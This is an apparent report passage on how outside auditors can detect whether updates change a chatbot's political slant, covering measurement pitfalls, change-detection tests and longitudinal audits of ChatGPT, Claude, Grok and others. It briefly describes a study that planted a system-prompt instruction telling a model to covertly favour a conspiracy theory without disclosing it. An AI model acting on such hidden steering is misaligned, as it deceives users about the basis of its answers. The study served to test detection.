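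The method fails when an update changes something other than the model's politics that affects the score, such as answer length. Removing the Post's word limit moved GPT-5.5's score by about 18 points with no change to the model. An update that made ChatGPT's answers shorter could have a similar effect in the opposite direction. The score would correctly reflect that users were reading fewer right-leaning arguments, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model's politics had moved.

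The Post's word limit is therefore useful for monitoring because it holds both versions to the same length, even though it makes the 80% a poor description of what ChatGPT users read. The test would need many more questions, though. With 30 independent answers from each version, it would usually detect a shift from 80% only if the shift were at least about 29 points.

Hedging can change a score in the same way. When Bućan and colleagues allowed a neutral answer and gave no political instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose neutral 6.4% of the time and Qwen3.6 Max Preview 81.6%. Suppose a model gives 80 neutral, 14 left-leaning and 6 right-leaning answers out of 100, a net left lean of 8. After an update, it hedges less and gives 40 neutral, 42 left-leaning and 18 right-leaning answers. The net lean has tripled to 24, although 70% of the non-neutral answers lean left both before and after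 the update.

Refusals distort the measurement more if the auditor leaves them out, as many do. Suppose a model gives 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning answers, and an update makes it refuse 20 of the questions on which it used to favour the left. The remaining answers split 40 to 40, so the auditor would report a ten-point move to the right even though none of those answers had changed. Questionnaires that force the model to choose an option can fail altogether. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 usually complied with an order to choose, but GPT-4 almost never did, so an auditor would have almost no GPT-4 answers to compare with the GPT-3.5 baseline.

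A change in how readily a model agrees also distorts its score on unbalanced questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 propositions in the Political Compass Test for which agreeing is the right-wing answer and only 20 for which it is the left-wing answer. A model that agreed with everything would score 0.26 to the right on a scale from −2 to +2. An update that made a model more likely to agree would look like a move to the right.

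Sometimes two measures move in opposite directions. Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude's prompt, an edit a provider can make in minutes. Claude's Sentiment Consistency rose and its Helpfulness Consistency fell by about as much. An auditor who tracked only the average of the two would have missed the edit.

The judge that scores the answers can change too, especially if it is a language model that another company updates. Auditors can guard against this by keeping the old answers and having one fixed judge score them together with the new ones, in random order and without dates. They can also add a few fixed test answers to every batch, as Khetan and Khetan did once. If the score of the balanced test answer moves from 15.5 to 20, the judge has changed. To catch changes in style, auditors can report, alongside the slant score, how long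 the answers are and how often the model refuses or answers neutrally. They can also check whether the shift remains among answers of similar length.

### Which form of slant is easiest to measure

The position a model takes is the easiest part of slant to measure. An auditor can ask yes-or-no questions and collect thousands of replies cheaply, and scorers agree on position more than on any other part of slant. The LessWrong replication's main judge matched the Post's labels on 178 of 180 answers. The wording of a question and who the model presumes is asking affect the level of slant, but an auditor can keep both fixed.

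Source preference is the next easiest to measure, provided that the chatbot shows its links. Counting them is mechanical, so the scorer adds little error. Unlike a questionnaire about rent caps, though, this measure requires the auditor to use the consumer product or an API with search, and to separate the effect of the update from changes in the web itself. If the chatbot draws on sources without naming them, an outsider has nothing to count, and source preference becomes the hardest of the three to measure.

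Framing is harder to measure than visible sources because every score depends on judgement. The auditor needs paired subjects or two versions side by side, the available scales are coarse, and a change in length or tone can be mistaken for a change in framing. Yet much of the slant may lie in framing. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), a Princeton audit of personalised answers, traced the slant it found to what the answers emphasised and found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

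## Tests built to flag a changed model

An auditor who can't score framing reliably can still find out whether an update has changed a chatbot's answers. Researchers have built several tests for this that outsiders can run using only what the API returns. The most sensitive ones can detect a single step of training, but they don't show whether the change is political.

### Comparing the meaning of whole answers

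Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, wanted to detect providers steering a chatbot towards an ideology. Their test has six steps:

1. Write a short list of open questions. They had GPT-4o write five for each experiment, such as "What role do you think government should play in addressing economic inequality?"
2. Ask each question several times and keep the answers as a baseline. Later, ask each one the same number of times again.
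3. Convert every answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate language model produces. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. Average the embeddings of the old answers, and do the same for the new ones.
5. Compare the two averages by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.
6. Work out how low the similarity could fall by chance. For each question, mix the old and new answers, deal them at random into two piles and recompute the similarity. If fewer than 5% of many such shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, report a change.

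The last step is a permutation test. It doesn't assume that answers vary in any particular way, because shuffling the answers shows how much their similarity varies by chance. The test shuffles answers only within each question, since differences between topics, such as schools and inequality, would hide any effect of the update.

Kröger and Barkett planted changes in the system prompt to see whether the test would find them. In one experiment, they added a sentence giving the model one of 20 religious outlooks, such as Christian, Buddhist or atheist. In another, they told it to sympathise with one of 20 conspiracy theories or political scandals, such as the claim that NASA staged the Moon landing, and to let this influence its answers without mentioning it. The questions in that experiment were about general politics, not the theory or scandal itself. They also rewrote Grok 4's published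 system prompt to favour conservative Christian values. For comparison, some pairs of batches used the same prompt.

| Planted change | Models | Comparisons per model | Share the test got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Sympathy with a conspiracy theory or scandal | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
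| Conservative Christian version of Grok 4's prompt | Grok 4 | 50 | 1.00 |

Across all the experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 planted changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons of identical prompts (2.6%).

These results don't show how small a slant the test can detect. Kröger and Barkett planted a whole outlook each time, and they didn't test progressively weaker versions or measure how many points each change moved the model's political positions. They also don't report how many answers they collected per question. If an update changed the position in 4 of every 100 answers, the average embedding would barely move, because the other 96 would differ only by run-to-run variation.

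The results also do not show that the test reacted to politics. In a published example about abortion, the model gave bulleted lists of common ground and disagreements under the neutral prompt, but wrote first-person paragraphs under a conservative Christian prompt. The change in layout and voice may have lowered the similarity as much as the change in view did. The comparison pairs used identical prompts, so no experiment changed the style without changing the politics.

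Other researchers built the underlying method, Prompt Detective, to check whether a company had copied someone's confidential system prompt. Kröger and Barkett report that it can react even to typing errors in the prompt. This sensitivity helps to catch a copied prompt, but it could also alert a political auditor when a provider had only corrected a spelling mistake.

### Scoring one property, with a tolerance

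Richter and colleagues avoid alarms over wording alone by first scoring each answer for one property. Their betting test compares only these scores, so new wording has no effect if the score stays the same. They tried the test on toxicity and translation quality, not on politics, but an auditor could use a slant score instead.

One test looked for changes in toxicity in three small open models, including Llama 3 8B. Perspective API scored each answer from 0 to 1, roughly the share of readers who would find it toxic. Fine-tuning each model on 50,000 unsafe answers produced ten altered versions. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test caught even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. When each original model was compared with itself on up to 4,000 prompts, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

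If an auditor scored positions on rent caps as yes or no, an ordinary test would have a threshold of about 4.4 points with 2,000 independent answers from each version, and about 3.1 points with 4,000. A betting test would probably do slightly worse at those sizes because it has to learn which way to bet, but it can detect changes that an average hides. Suppose a chatbot gave only mild answers in August, but in September leaned strongly left half the time and strongly right the other half. Its average slant would stay the same, but the wider spread of scores would reveal the change.

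The auditor must also choose how much change the test tolerates. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues ran the same Llama 3 model with two sampling settings, which control how randomly it chooses tokens, and set the tolerance at the distance between the two sets of toxicity scores. They then fine-tuned the model on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and writing code. All five versions became more toxic, and with low tolerances and 4,000 answers the test detected every one. The version trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences became more toxic than a model deliberately tuned to refuse less. An update with no political purpose might shift political answers in the same way.

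In the translation experiments, the results depended heavily on the tolerance, which Richter and colleagues set at the difference made by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. With small models, the test needed only about 100 translations to tell Llama 3 from Aya, a model built for many languages. With larger models, the worked examples made a much bigger difference, so the tolerance was about eight times as large. The test then detected no difference in any of ten runs of up to 600 translations, although Aya's average score was about 55% higher than Llama's.

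An auditor testing for political slant could face the same problem. Rewording a question can change a chatbot's score a lot, so a tolerance based on rewording might be too wide to detect the shifts the auditor is looking for.

Richter and colleagues also warn that their test isn't designed for isolated changes that don't show up in general testing. A shift confined to answers on rent caps could be one of these.

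### The probabilities behind one token

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model has changed can find out from one-token replies. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely candidates along with each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these values for the top 5 to 20 candidates. They repeat the request, average each candidate's values and measure how much the averages have changed since an earlier period. They then use a permutation test to check whether the change exceeds run-to-run variation.

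The letter "x" works as a test prompt, even though it has nothing to do with politics, because fine-tuning normally alters all of a model's weights. Training on questions about rent therefore also shifts the probabilities of what follows "x".

To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, ranging from barely changed to ruined. The smallest fine-tuning change was one training step on one real conversation. They scored each test by the chance that it would find a larger difference between the original and an altered version than between the original and itself. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1.

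| Test | Average score over all alterations | Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking reliably detected the single training step. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning. One step of either kind probably changes political answers by far less than a point, but the experiments did not include political questions.

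Chauvin and colleagues also used the test to monitor 189 API endpoints (addresses that each serve one model from one company), querying each one every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Open-weight models, which many companies host, accounted for 34 of the suspected changes. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change, and one of xAI's 14 did. Customers expect these API endpoints to stay the same, so the figures don't show how often consumer chatbots change.

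The field study needed a less sensitive test than the laboratory one, because nobody knew when the models had really changed and a sensitive test would have raised too many doubtful alarms. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the difference between two successive 24-hour periods was 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and exceeded 1 on the logarithmic scale. The second condition means that the probabilities of the listed tokens had changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. Many smaller changes could have gone uncounted.

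Even with this strict rule, an alarm doesn't show what changed. Chauvin and colleagues found that on one endpoint the probabilities stayed the same but belonged to different tokens, which they attribute to a superficial change in how the software splits text. They asked several companies about earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it made changes regularly.

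The method also depends on what a company's API allows. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned log probabilities. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

### Tests that need only text

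In 2026 Chauvin and colleagues presented a test that doesn't require access to the model's token probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At the lowest temperature, a model normally starts its answer to a prompt with the same token every time, even after a small change to its weights. With a tied prompt, the first token varies between the two. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

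Such prompts are easy to find. The auditor sends a large number of very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. This found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The auditor then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline, and each later check takes only three answers per prompt.

Asking five prompts three times each can be enough to detect a change. If two tokens are exactly tied on a prompt, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. After an update that has broken all five ties, it happens every time. This is also why Chauvin and colleagues got better results from asking five prompts 10 times each than from asking one prompt 50 times.

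At about $2.20 a year for hourly checks, the test scored 0.9 on a wider set of altered models and 0.87 on a single step of fine-tuning. The next best test that used only text scored 0.61 at that price. A 23-day field trial on 53 endpoints found eight lasting changes. A public record confirmed one of them, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another twice its size but kept the old name.

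*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for auditors who have a genuine copy of an open-weight model. The auditor sends 100 ordinary questions to the API once each and has the local copy answer each question 100 times. Each answer is scored by how often it uses tokens that the genuine model considers unlikely, and the auditor ranks the API's answer to each question among the 100 local ones. The ranks should spread evenly if the models are the same, so if they cluster near one end, the API is probably running a different model.

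This test detected hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safety rules, and it detected fine-tuning within the first pass through 500 training examples. It was only moderately good at finding models whose weights the researchers had rounded to 4 bits to save computing costs. It and the two rival tests almost always missed rounding to 8 bits. An outside auditor can't use it on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because it needs the genuine model.

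One of the rival tests, which compared answers letter by letter, reported a difference every time in one company's version of the model Mistral 7B. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the test reported a difference 21% of the time.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that can be used on closed models. It repeatedly asks a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Different models pick each option at different rates, so those rates work as a fingerprint. With five questions and 250 requests, the test had high detection rates when the researchers swapped one of 16 models for another. Changing a model's configuration could also set off the test, even when the model itself was the same. The researchers designed the test to catch companies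 that resell access to a famous model and secretly supply a cheaper one, but an auditor could store a model's fingerprint before an update and compare it with a later one.

### What an alarm is worth to a political auditor

A change in a chatbot's stated favourite colour can show that the model has changed, but it doesn't show what the model thinks of rent caps. Tests differ in how much the auditor still has to find out after they flag a change.

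| Test | What the auditor needs | Smallest change it caught in controlled trials | What the auditor knows after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities from the API | One training step | Something changed |
| Tied prompts | One-token answers | One training step, somewhat less reliably | Something changed |
| Rank-based test | Answers and a genuine copy of the model | Fine-tuning on 500 examples | The model is not the genuine one, or runs with different instructions |
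| Favourite letters, numbers and colours | Short answers and a stored fingerprint | Replacement by another model | The model or its configuration changed |
| Embeddings of political answers | Full answers to political questions | A new outlook in the system prompt | Answers on politics changed in some way |
| Betting test with a score | Full answers and a reliable scorer | Early versions of a model trained on unsafe answers | The scored property changed |

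The trials used different models and alterations, so the rows don't give a strict ranking. But the overall pattern arises because the tests at the top use whatever part of the output changes most when the weights change, and that part is rarely political. A slant score uses only the political content, so it needs thousands of answers to detect a shift of a few points.

An auditor can chain the tests so that a cheap one decides when to run an expensive one. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their hourly check to trigger fuller investigations, and Richter and colleagues propose their own test as a screen before large evaluations. For political slant, a chain could run like this:

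1. Before any alarm, collect a large baseline of answers to political questions, along with some on other subjects, such as recipes.
2. Run a sensitive test every hour.
3. After an alarm, ask all the questions again and compare the embeddings. If answers about rent caps and answers about recipes have moved equally far, the update may have changed only the style.
4. Score the political answers, old and new together, to measure the direction and size of any shift.

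Repeating the political test only after an alarm uses the auditor's money better than repeating it every week. Suppose the auditor can afford 260,000 answers a year. Weekly testing would allow 5,000 answers a week, and comparing each week with the one before would usually detect a shift of 2.8 points if the answers were independent. If alarms came about once a year, as on the endpoints in the field study, the auditor could instead collect 130,000 answers at the start and 130,000 straight after the alarm, which would lower the detectable shift to about 0.55 points. If the chatbot changed every month, each batch would be about 20,000 answers and the detectable shift would be 1.4 points. The auditor would then run 12 political tests a year instead of 52, and so expect fewer false positives.

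If the slant score moves in a week when the sensitive test detects no sign of a new model, the auditor should first suspect a change in the web pages the chatbot finds, a change in the judge that scores the answers, or chance.

The weak point is the trigger prompt. If a provider changes only how it handles political questions, for example by routing them to another model, the reply to a trigger such as "x" stays the same and the test misses the change. The auditor can reduce this risk by including political prompts among the triggers. All these tests also assume that the auditor gets the same system as the public.

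If an API returns log probabilities, the trigger could be a yes-or-no question about the rent cap, and the probability of "yes" would also measure the model's position. If that probability typically varied by 5 percentage points between identical requests, the auditor would need about 25 requests per version to detect a move from 50% to 54%, compared with about 2,450 yes/no answers. The 5-point figure is an assumption, and none of these studies tried the method. It would also cover only one question with a forced one-word answer, and would miss any change in how the model frames the issue.

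## Repeated audits of deployed chatbots

Researchers who test a detection method on models they have altered know which versions changed, but nobody outside the company that runs a live chatbot knows whether or when it has changed. Log-probability tracking can't help with consumer products, which show users only text. Several groups have therefore asked chatbots the same political questions every day or every week and looked for changes in the answers.

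### Five configurations, twice a day for a month

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested five chatbot configurations through their ordinary chat windows from 13 September to 12 October 2026. They were Mistral's Vibe, Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Twice a day, in a fresh temporary chat, each one scored 40 actions of the last four US administrations, from Obama's to Trump's second. Each action received a score from −5 to +5 for how much it would harm or help Americans over the following 50 years. The chatbots also scored 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5, and gave a confidence rating and a short comment with every score. The study collected 16,500 judgments in total.

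The second run of each day repeated the first prompt immediately, so the difference between them is run-to-run variation. The two scores for the same action differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Scores from consecutive days differed by another 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes most of this extra difference to the order of the list, which changed every day, because one day's news can hardly change the verdict on a law passed years ago. Over longer gaps, most of the chatbots barely drifted. Gemini's and Claude's scores 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that usually separated two different chatbots on the same day.

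Three changes stood out from this steady background.

Mistral's answers changed on 27 September, when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface that called the incognito mode "Temporary chat". The comments became three to four times longer, confidence fell by about a point and the scores became milder. These changes appeared together and lasted to the end of the month. According to its release notes, Mistral had been moving accounts in phases since 14 September, so for about two weeks two people asking it the same question may have reached different systems. An auditor with one account could date the change only by the day that account moved.

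The study asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends, and the answers revealed a change in Sonnet 5. Sonnet usually answered January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were 16% longer, it rated the reforms as less beneficial, and it scored actions zero about twice as often. A chatbot's statements about itself are weak evidence, but when Sonnet went back to answering January on 22 September, its comments also returned to their normal length for that one day. Vasilyev concludes that Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

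A shift in Opus 5's scores came with no such clue. On five days between 15 and 21 September, the model scored the actions much closer to zero at both effort settings. At high effort, the share of scores at exactly zero rose from 0.3% to 8.0%, and comments with words such as "uncertain" or "contested" became twice as common. Its reported knowledge cutoff and the length of its comments did not change, so the shift was visible only in its judgments. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although the study kept using Opus 5.

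| Measure | Mistral, before and after 27 September | Sonnet 5, usual and unusual days | Opus 5 at high effort, usual and unusual days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of action scores, ignoring plus or minus | 3.20 → 2.50 | Little change | 2.80 → 2.04 |
| Confidence in action scores (1 to 5) | 4.05 → 2.92 | Little change | 3.16 → 2.68 |
| Reform scores (1 to 5) | 3.80 → 3.16 | 3.67 → 3.41 | 3.80 → 3.47 |
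| Comment length in characters | 31 → 90 (on actions) | 71 → 83 (all comments) | No change |
| Sign outside the judgments | New interface | Different stated knowledge cutoff | None |

If the average absolute value of Opus's scores fell by 0.76, the scores must have moved by at least that much on average. For five days, Opus 5's judgments therefore differed from its usual ones about as much as a rival chatbot's would have.

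It is harder to say whether this was a political shift. All five configurations gave the Obama and Biden administrations positive averages and both Trump administrations negative ones. Averaged over the five, actions by Democratic presidents scored about 4.3 points higher than those by Republican ones. If every score shrank towards zero by 27%, as Opus's did on average, that gap would narrow by about 1.2 points. An auditor tracking the gap would report a large move to the right, while one counting only whether each score was positive or negative would find little change, because a shrinking score keeps its sign unless it reaches zero. The extra zeros and the words of doubt suggest that Opus had become less likely to give a firm judgement, whichever president it was rating.

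### How small a change could such a study find?

Each configuration gave 80 action scores a day, but they came from only two replies. A reply that is cautious about one action is probably cautious about the other 39, so the daily average is a safer unit of analysis. Suppose an update falls in the middle of a 30-day study and its effect lasts. By the usual formula, the shift would have to be about one standard deviation of the daily averages for the auditor to detect it. This standard deviation measures how much the chatbot ordinarily varies from day to day. A change that lasted only five days would have to be 1.4 standard deviations, and a change that lasted one day nearly three.

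Those figures apply only if the auditor knows which days to compare. Vasilyev had to find them after the month was over, and warns that smaller changes may have gone unnoticed. Choosing days after seeing the data also makes a difference look more convincing than it is, since anyone can pick the five lowest days out of nine. For Opus, the study therefore compared all days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all days after it, a split that did not depend on the data. Eleven of 12 measures still differed at the 5% level, but they are not independent evidence, because they come from the same replies and the two effort settings moved almost together. The test also treats the days as interchangeable. If server conditions persist for several days, neighbouring days resemble each other, and chance differences between periods become more common than the test allows for.

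The study is a preprint by one independent researcher and used one English prompt for each set of items. Claude Opus 5 helped choose the actions and reforms that it later judged, and three of the five configurations came from Anthropic. The Mistral change is the best-supported finding because the company documented the migration and because, on five of the eight measures, the daily scores before and after the switch did not overlap. The evidence for the Sonnet and Opus changes is statistical, but the dataset is public, so others can rerun the tests.

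### Drifting right, or towards the middle

A month is too short to show whether chatbots are drifting slowly in one direction. For *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, and the shifts often coincided with new model versions. The models also hedged more over time.

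Regular measurement makes a small drift like this visible. If the answers were independent and scored yes or no, comparing 200 answers from the first week with 200 from the last would usually detect only a shift of about 14 points or more. Fitting a line through all 36 weeks would detect a steady drift of about 6 points over the whole period. A single jump halfway through, such as a new version might cause, would be detectable at a little over 3 points, because there would be 3,600 answers on each side of it.

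Part of the drift may be hedging, because a left-leaning model scores closer to the middle when it hedges more. The same pattern appeared suddenly in the Opus episode.

Researchers can also study drift by testing older versions of a model. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, used dated identifiers, which let API customers request one fixed version of a model. They compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 over 4,000 answers and found that the newer models looked less left-leaning. *“Turning right”?*, by Yifei Liu and colleagues, ran more than 3,000 Political Compass Tests on versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*). All of the versions stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart, but the later ones sat further right.

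Dated versions remove much of the uncertainty, because the auditor can ask each one the same questions, score the answers the same way, and know exactly which version gave each answer. But auditors reach these versions through the API, so they miss any changes the provider made to ChatGPT while the dated version stayed fixed. The method also stops working once the provider withdraws an old version.

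Brookings, by contrast, reported that mainstream chatbots had not changed much in response to the new politics in Washington, with Grok the one clear exception. Both findings may be right, because the Brookings quiz could have missed a drift that Nogueira and colleagues describe as small. Brookings collected 240 answers from a chatbot on 80 questions, which is enough to detect a shift of about 13 points if every answer is independent. Reports of no change therefore need to include the smallest shift the test could detect, just as reports of change need to include a false alarm rate.

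### Telling an update from the news

During an election campaign, a chatbot's answers may move because of the news and not because of an update.

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tried to separate changes in the models from the effects of news. They put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. Some questions should have had steady answers, such as what the debate over healthcare was about before 2024. Answers to others, such as who would win, could change with events. Four of the models could search the internet. The other eight had no internet access, so news couldn't explain any change in their answers to the steady questions.

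The researchers converted each answer to an embedding and measured its distance from that model's average answer to the same question. Several models' answers shifted abruptly and stayed different. The shift on 2 October appeared only in GPT-4o, just after OpenAI had pointed the name "gpt-4o" at a newer version. The shifts on 3 and 24 September have no known explanation.

The step on 3 September is puzzling because it appeared in Claude and GPT models at the same time, though not in Gemini, and rival companies seldom update their models on the same day. Cen and colleagues had also requested a fixed, dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which shouldn't have changed. The change may have been in the researchers' own setup, though they don't suggest this themselves. They do note that the Perplexity model in the study switched to a different version that day, so at least one part of the setup changed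 then. Another step, in the version of GPT-4o with web search, probably did come from the setup. The researchers cut answers off after 128 tokens to save money, and the number of incomplete answers rose at about that time.

Even the real steps were small. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted how voters would rate Kamala Harris and wrote that its figure "still reflects a net unfavorable rating". The next day it wrote that the figure "still reflects the challenges she faces in public perception". The second wording is kinder to Harris and, if typical, would be a small slant in framing. But the embeddings show only that the text changed, and one pair of sentences can't establish a direction.

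This step was also clearer in Claude's answers to questions about current events than in its answers to the steady questions, even though the model was offline. An auditor who used only the steady questions, to keep out the news, might have missed it. Using both kinds of question takes more queries but covers updates that affect only topical subjects.

Other chatbots can also serve as a control. If all of their scores shift by a similar amount during a campaign, the cause is probably a campaign event, whereas an update is more likely if only one chatbot's scores shift. In Vasilyev's data, Mistral's scores moved 40% closer to the average of the other four, which were exposed to the same news on the same days.

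### Records of what models refuse

AI Watchman, a public monitoring system, tests models on text that doesn't change, so that the news can't alter the test. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues and fixed the version of each one. Every two weeks, the system asks OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat all the articles, in English and Chinese. A model that declines to repeat an article on gun policy is refusing the subject, since neither the request nor the article can have become more offensive. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the articles on average.

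The researchers noticed that GPT-4.1 began refusing far more articles related to Israel in August 2025, and that GPT-5 began refusing articles about abortion pills in early September, while Texas legislators were passing a bill on the pills. Metaxa and Engler, one of whom helped build AI Watchman, add that the abortion refusals returned to their earlier level a week later. OpenAI had announced neither change.

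Both rises are weaker evidence than they first appear. Each topic has at most about ten articles, so two extra refusals can raise its refusal rate by 20 percentage points. If every article had an independent 2% chance of refusal, about seven of the 421 topics would show two or more refusals by chance in each round. Chance matters less if the same articles are refused each time. Still, a rise that lasted a week probably rests on one round of answers, because the system sent its questions every two weeks. The researchers linked the rises to events in Gaza and Texas after the fact, and they present both findings as leads for further investigation.

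The models' stated reasons for refusing don't settle the matter either. In its first round, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as its reason for 103 of 166 refusals, although it repeated many longer texts. From 15 August the researchers shortened articles refused for their length and tried again. This should have lowered the refusal rate, so it can't easily explain the rise in refusals on Israel, but the records before and after that date come from slightly different tests.

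A refusal record also gives no information about the articles a model does repeat. It can show that a model refuses to repeat one side's articles more often than the other's, but a model that repeated every article and then slanted its own answers would have a perfect score.

### Running old versions again

AI Watchman and the daily surveys work only if someone starts them before the update. The New York Times avoided this limit for Grok in 2025 by using system prompts that xAI had published. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the test with the prompts that xAI had used at various dates.

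One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". Musk then accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" on this subject and promised a fix. With the prompt of 6 July, which told it to give politically incorrect answers, Grok said the left had been linked to more violent incidents. By 11 July, the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

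This experiment is much stronger evidence of a cause than the daily surveys, because the reporters changed only the prompt. They also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* notes that the newspaper's analysis covered subtler changes than that summer's scandals.

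Replaying a prompt, like reading one, cannot detect changes that a company makes through training. The share of questions whose answers moved measures how widespread the shift was but not how large.

### Real accounts around an election

Most of these audits used an API. Cen and colleagues considered testing the chatbots directly but decided against it because the companies limited how many messages an account could send and past chats influenced later answers. A clean test would have needed new accounts every day.

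In the last four days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent the same political questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two LLM judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) and were not told which answers had used memory.

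The researchers asked twice under each setting, which let them measure run-to-run variation for every user. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 SD more than two answers under the same setting, about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. The effect was larger for news about local campaign events, where answers with and without memory were at least a point apart 38% of the time, compared with 24% for two answers under the same setting.

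Nobody could see a difference of 0.10 SD by reading one answer. An auditor comparing two independent groups of accounts would need about 1,600 answers from each to detect it reliably. Personalisation through memory pulled Democrats' and Republicans' answers 0.19 SD apart, but an effect of this size hardly changes an average. If an auditor's panel went from 50% to 60% Democrats, the average would move by about 0.02 SD.

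The greater risk is that an update changes the personalisation. If OpenAI doubled the shift towards each user's party, answers to Democrats would move left and answers to Republicans would move right, but the average over a balanced panel would not change. An auditor using the API or an empty account would not detect the change. Turning memory off doesn't make an account anonymous, since the model often still has access to the user's name and approximate location.

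About a week after the vote, between 11 and 14 November, Princeton CITP repeated the audit with 167 users from the same states. The largest change was in the sources ChatGPT cited. For the election, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles official voting information. Before the vote, 78% of the answers to people asking for voting advice cited Democracy Works, and afterwards none did.

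| Measure | 31 October to 3 November | 11 to 14 November |
|---|---|---|
| Voting-advice answers that cited Democracy Works | 78% | 0% |
| All answers that cited Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics | 38% | 10% |
| Voting-advice answers that named a better candidate for the user | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |
| Average length of voting-advice answers | 506 words | 377 words |
| Average distance of voting advice from neutral | 0.60 points | 0.76 points |
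| Average distance of all answers from neutral | 0.71 points | 0.66 points |

An auditor with a baseline would need very few answers to notice that ChatGPT had stopped citing Democracy Works. If ChatGPT still cited it 78% of the time, the chance of five independent answers all omitting it would be about one in 2,000. An audit through the API might have missed the loss, though, because OpenAI had built the connection into ChatGPT. This is by far the largest shift in any of these studies, but losing an official voting guide doesn't obviously favour either party.

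After the vote, ChatGPT named a best match for the user's priorities in 5.5% of its voting-advice answers, up from 0.3%, and most of the candidates it named were Democrats. The voting advice became more slanted while the average slant of all answers fell, so an auditor who pooled everything into one score would have reported that ChatGPT had become more neutral. The researchers also repeated a set of news questions, which scored −0.93 before the election and −0.92 after it, suggesting that the judges had not changed.

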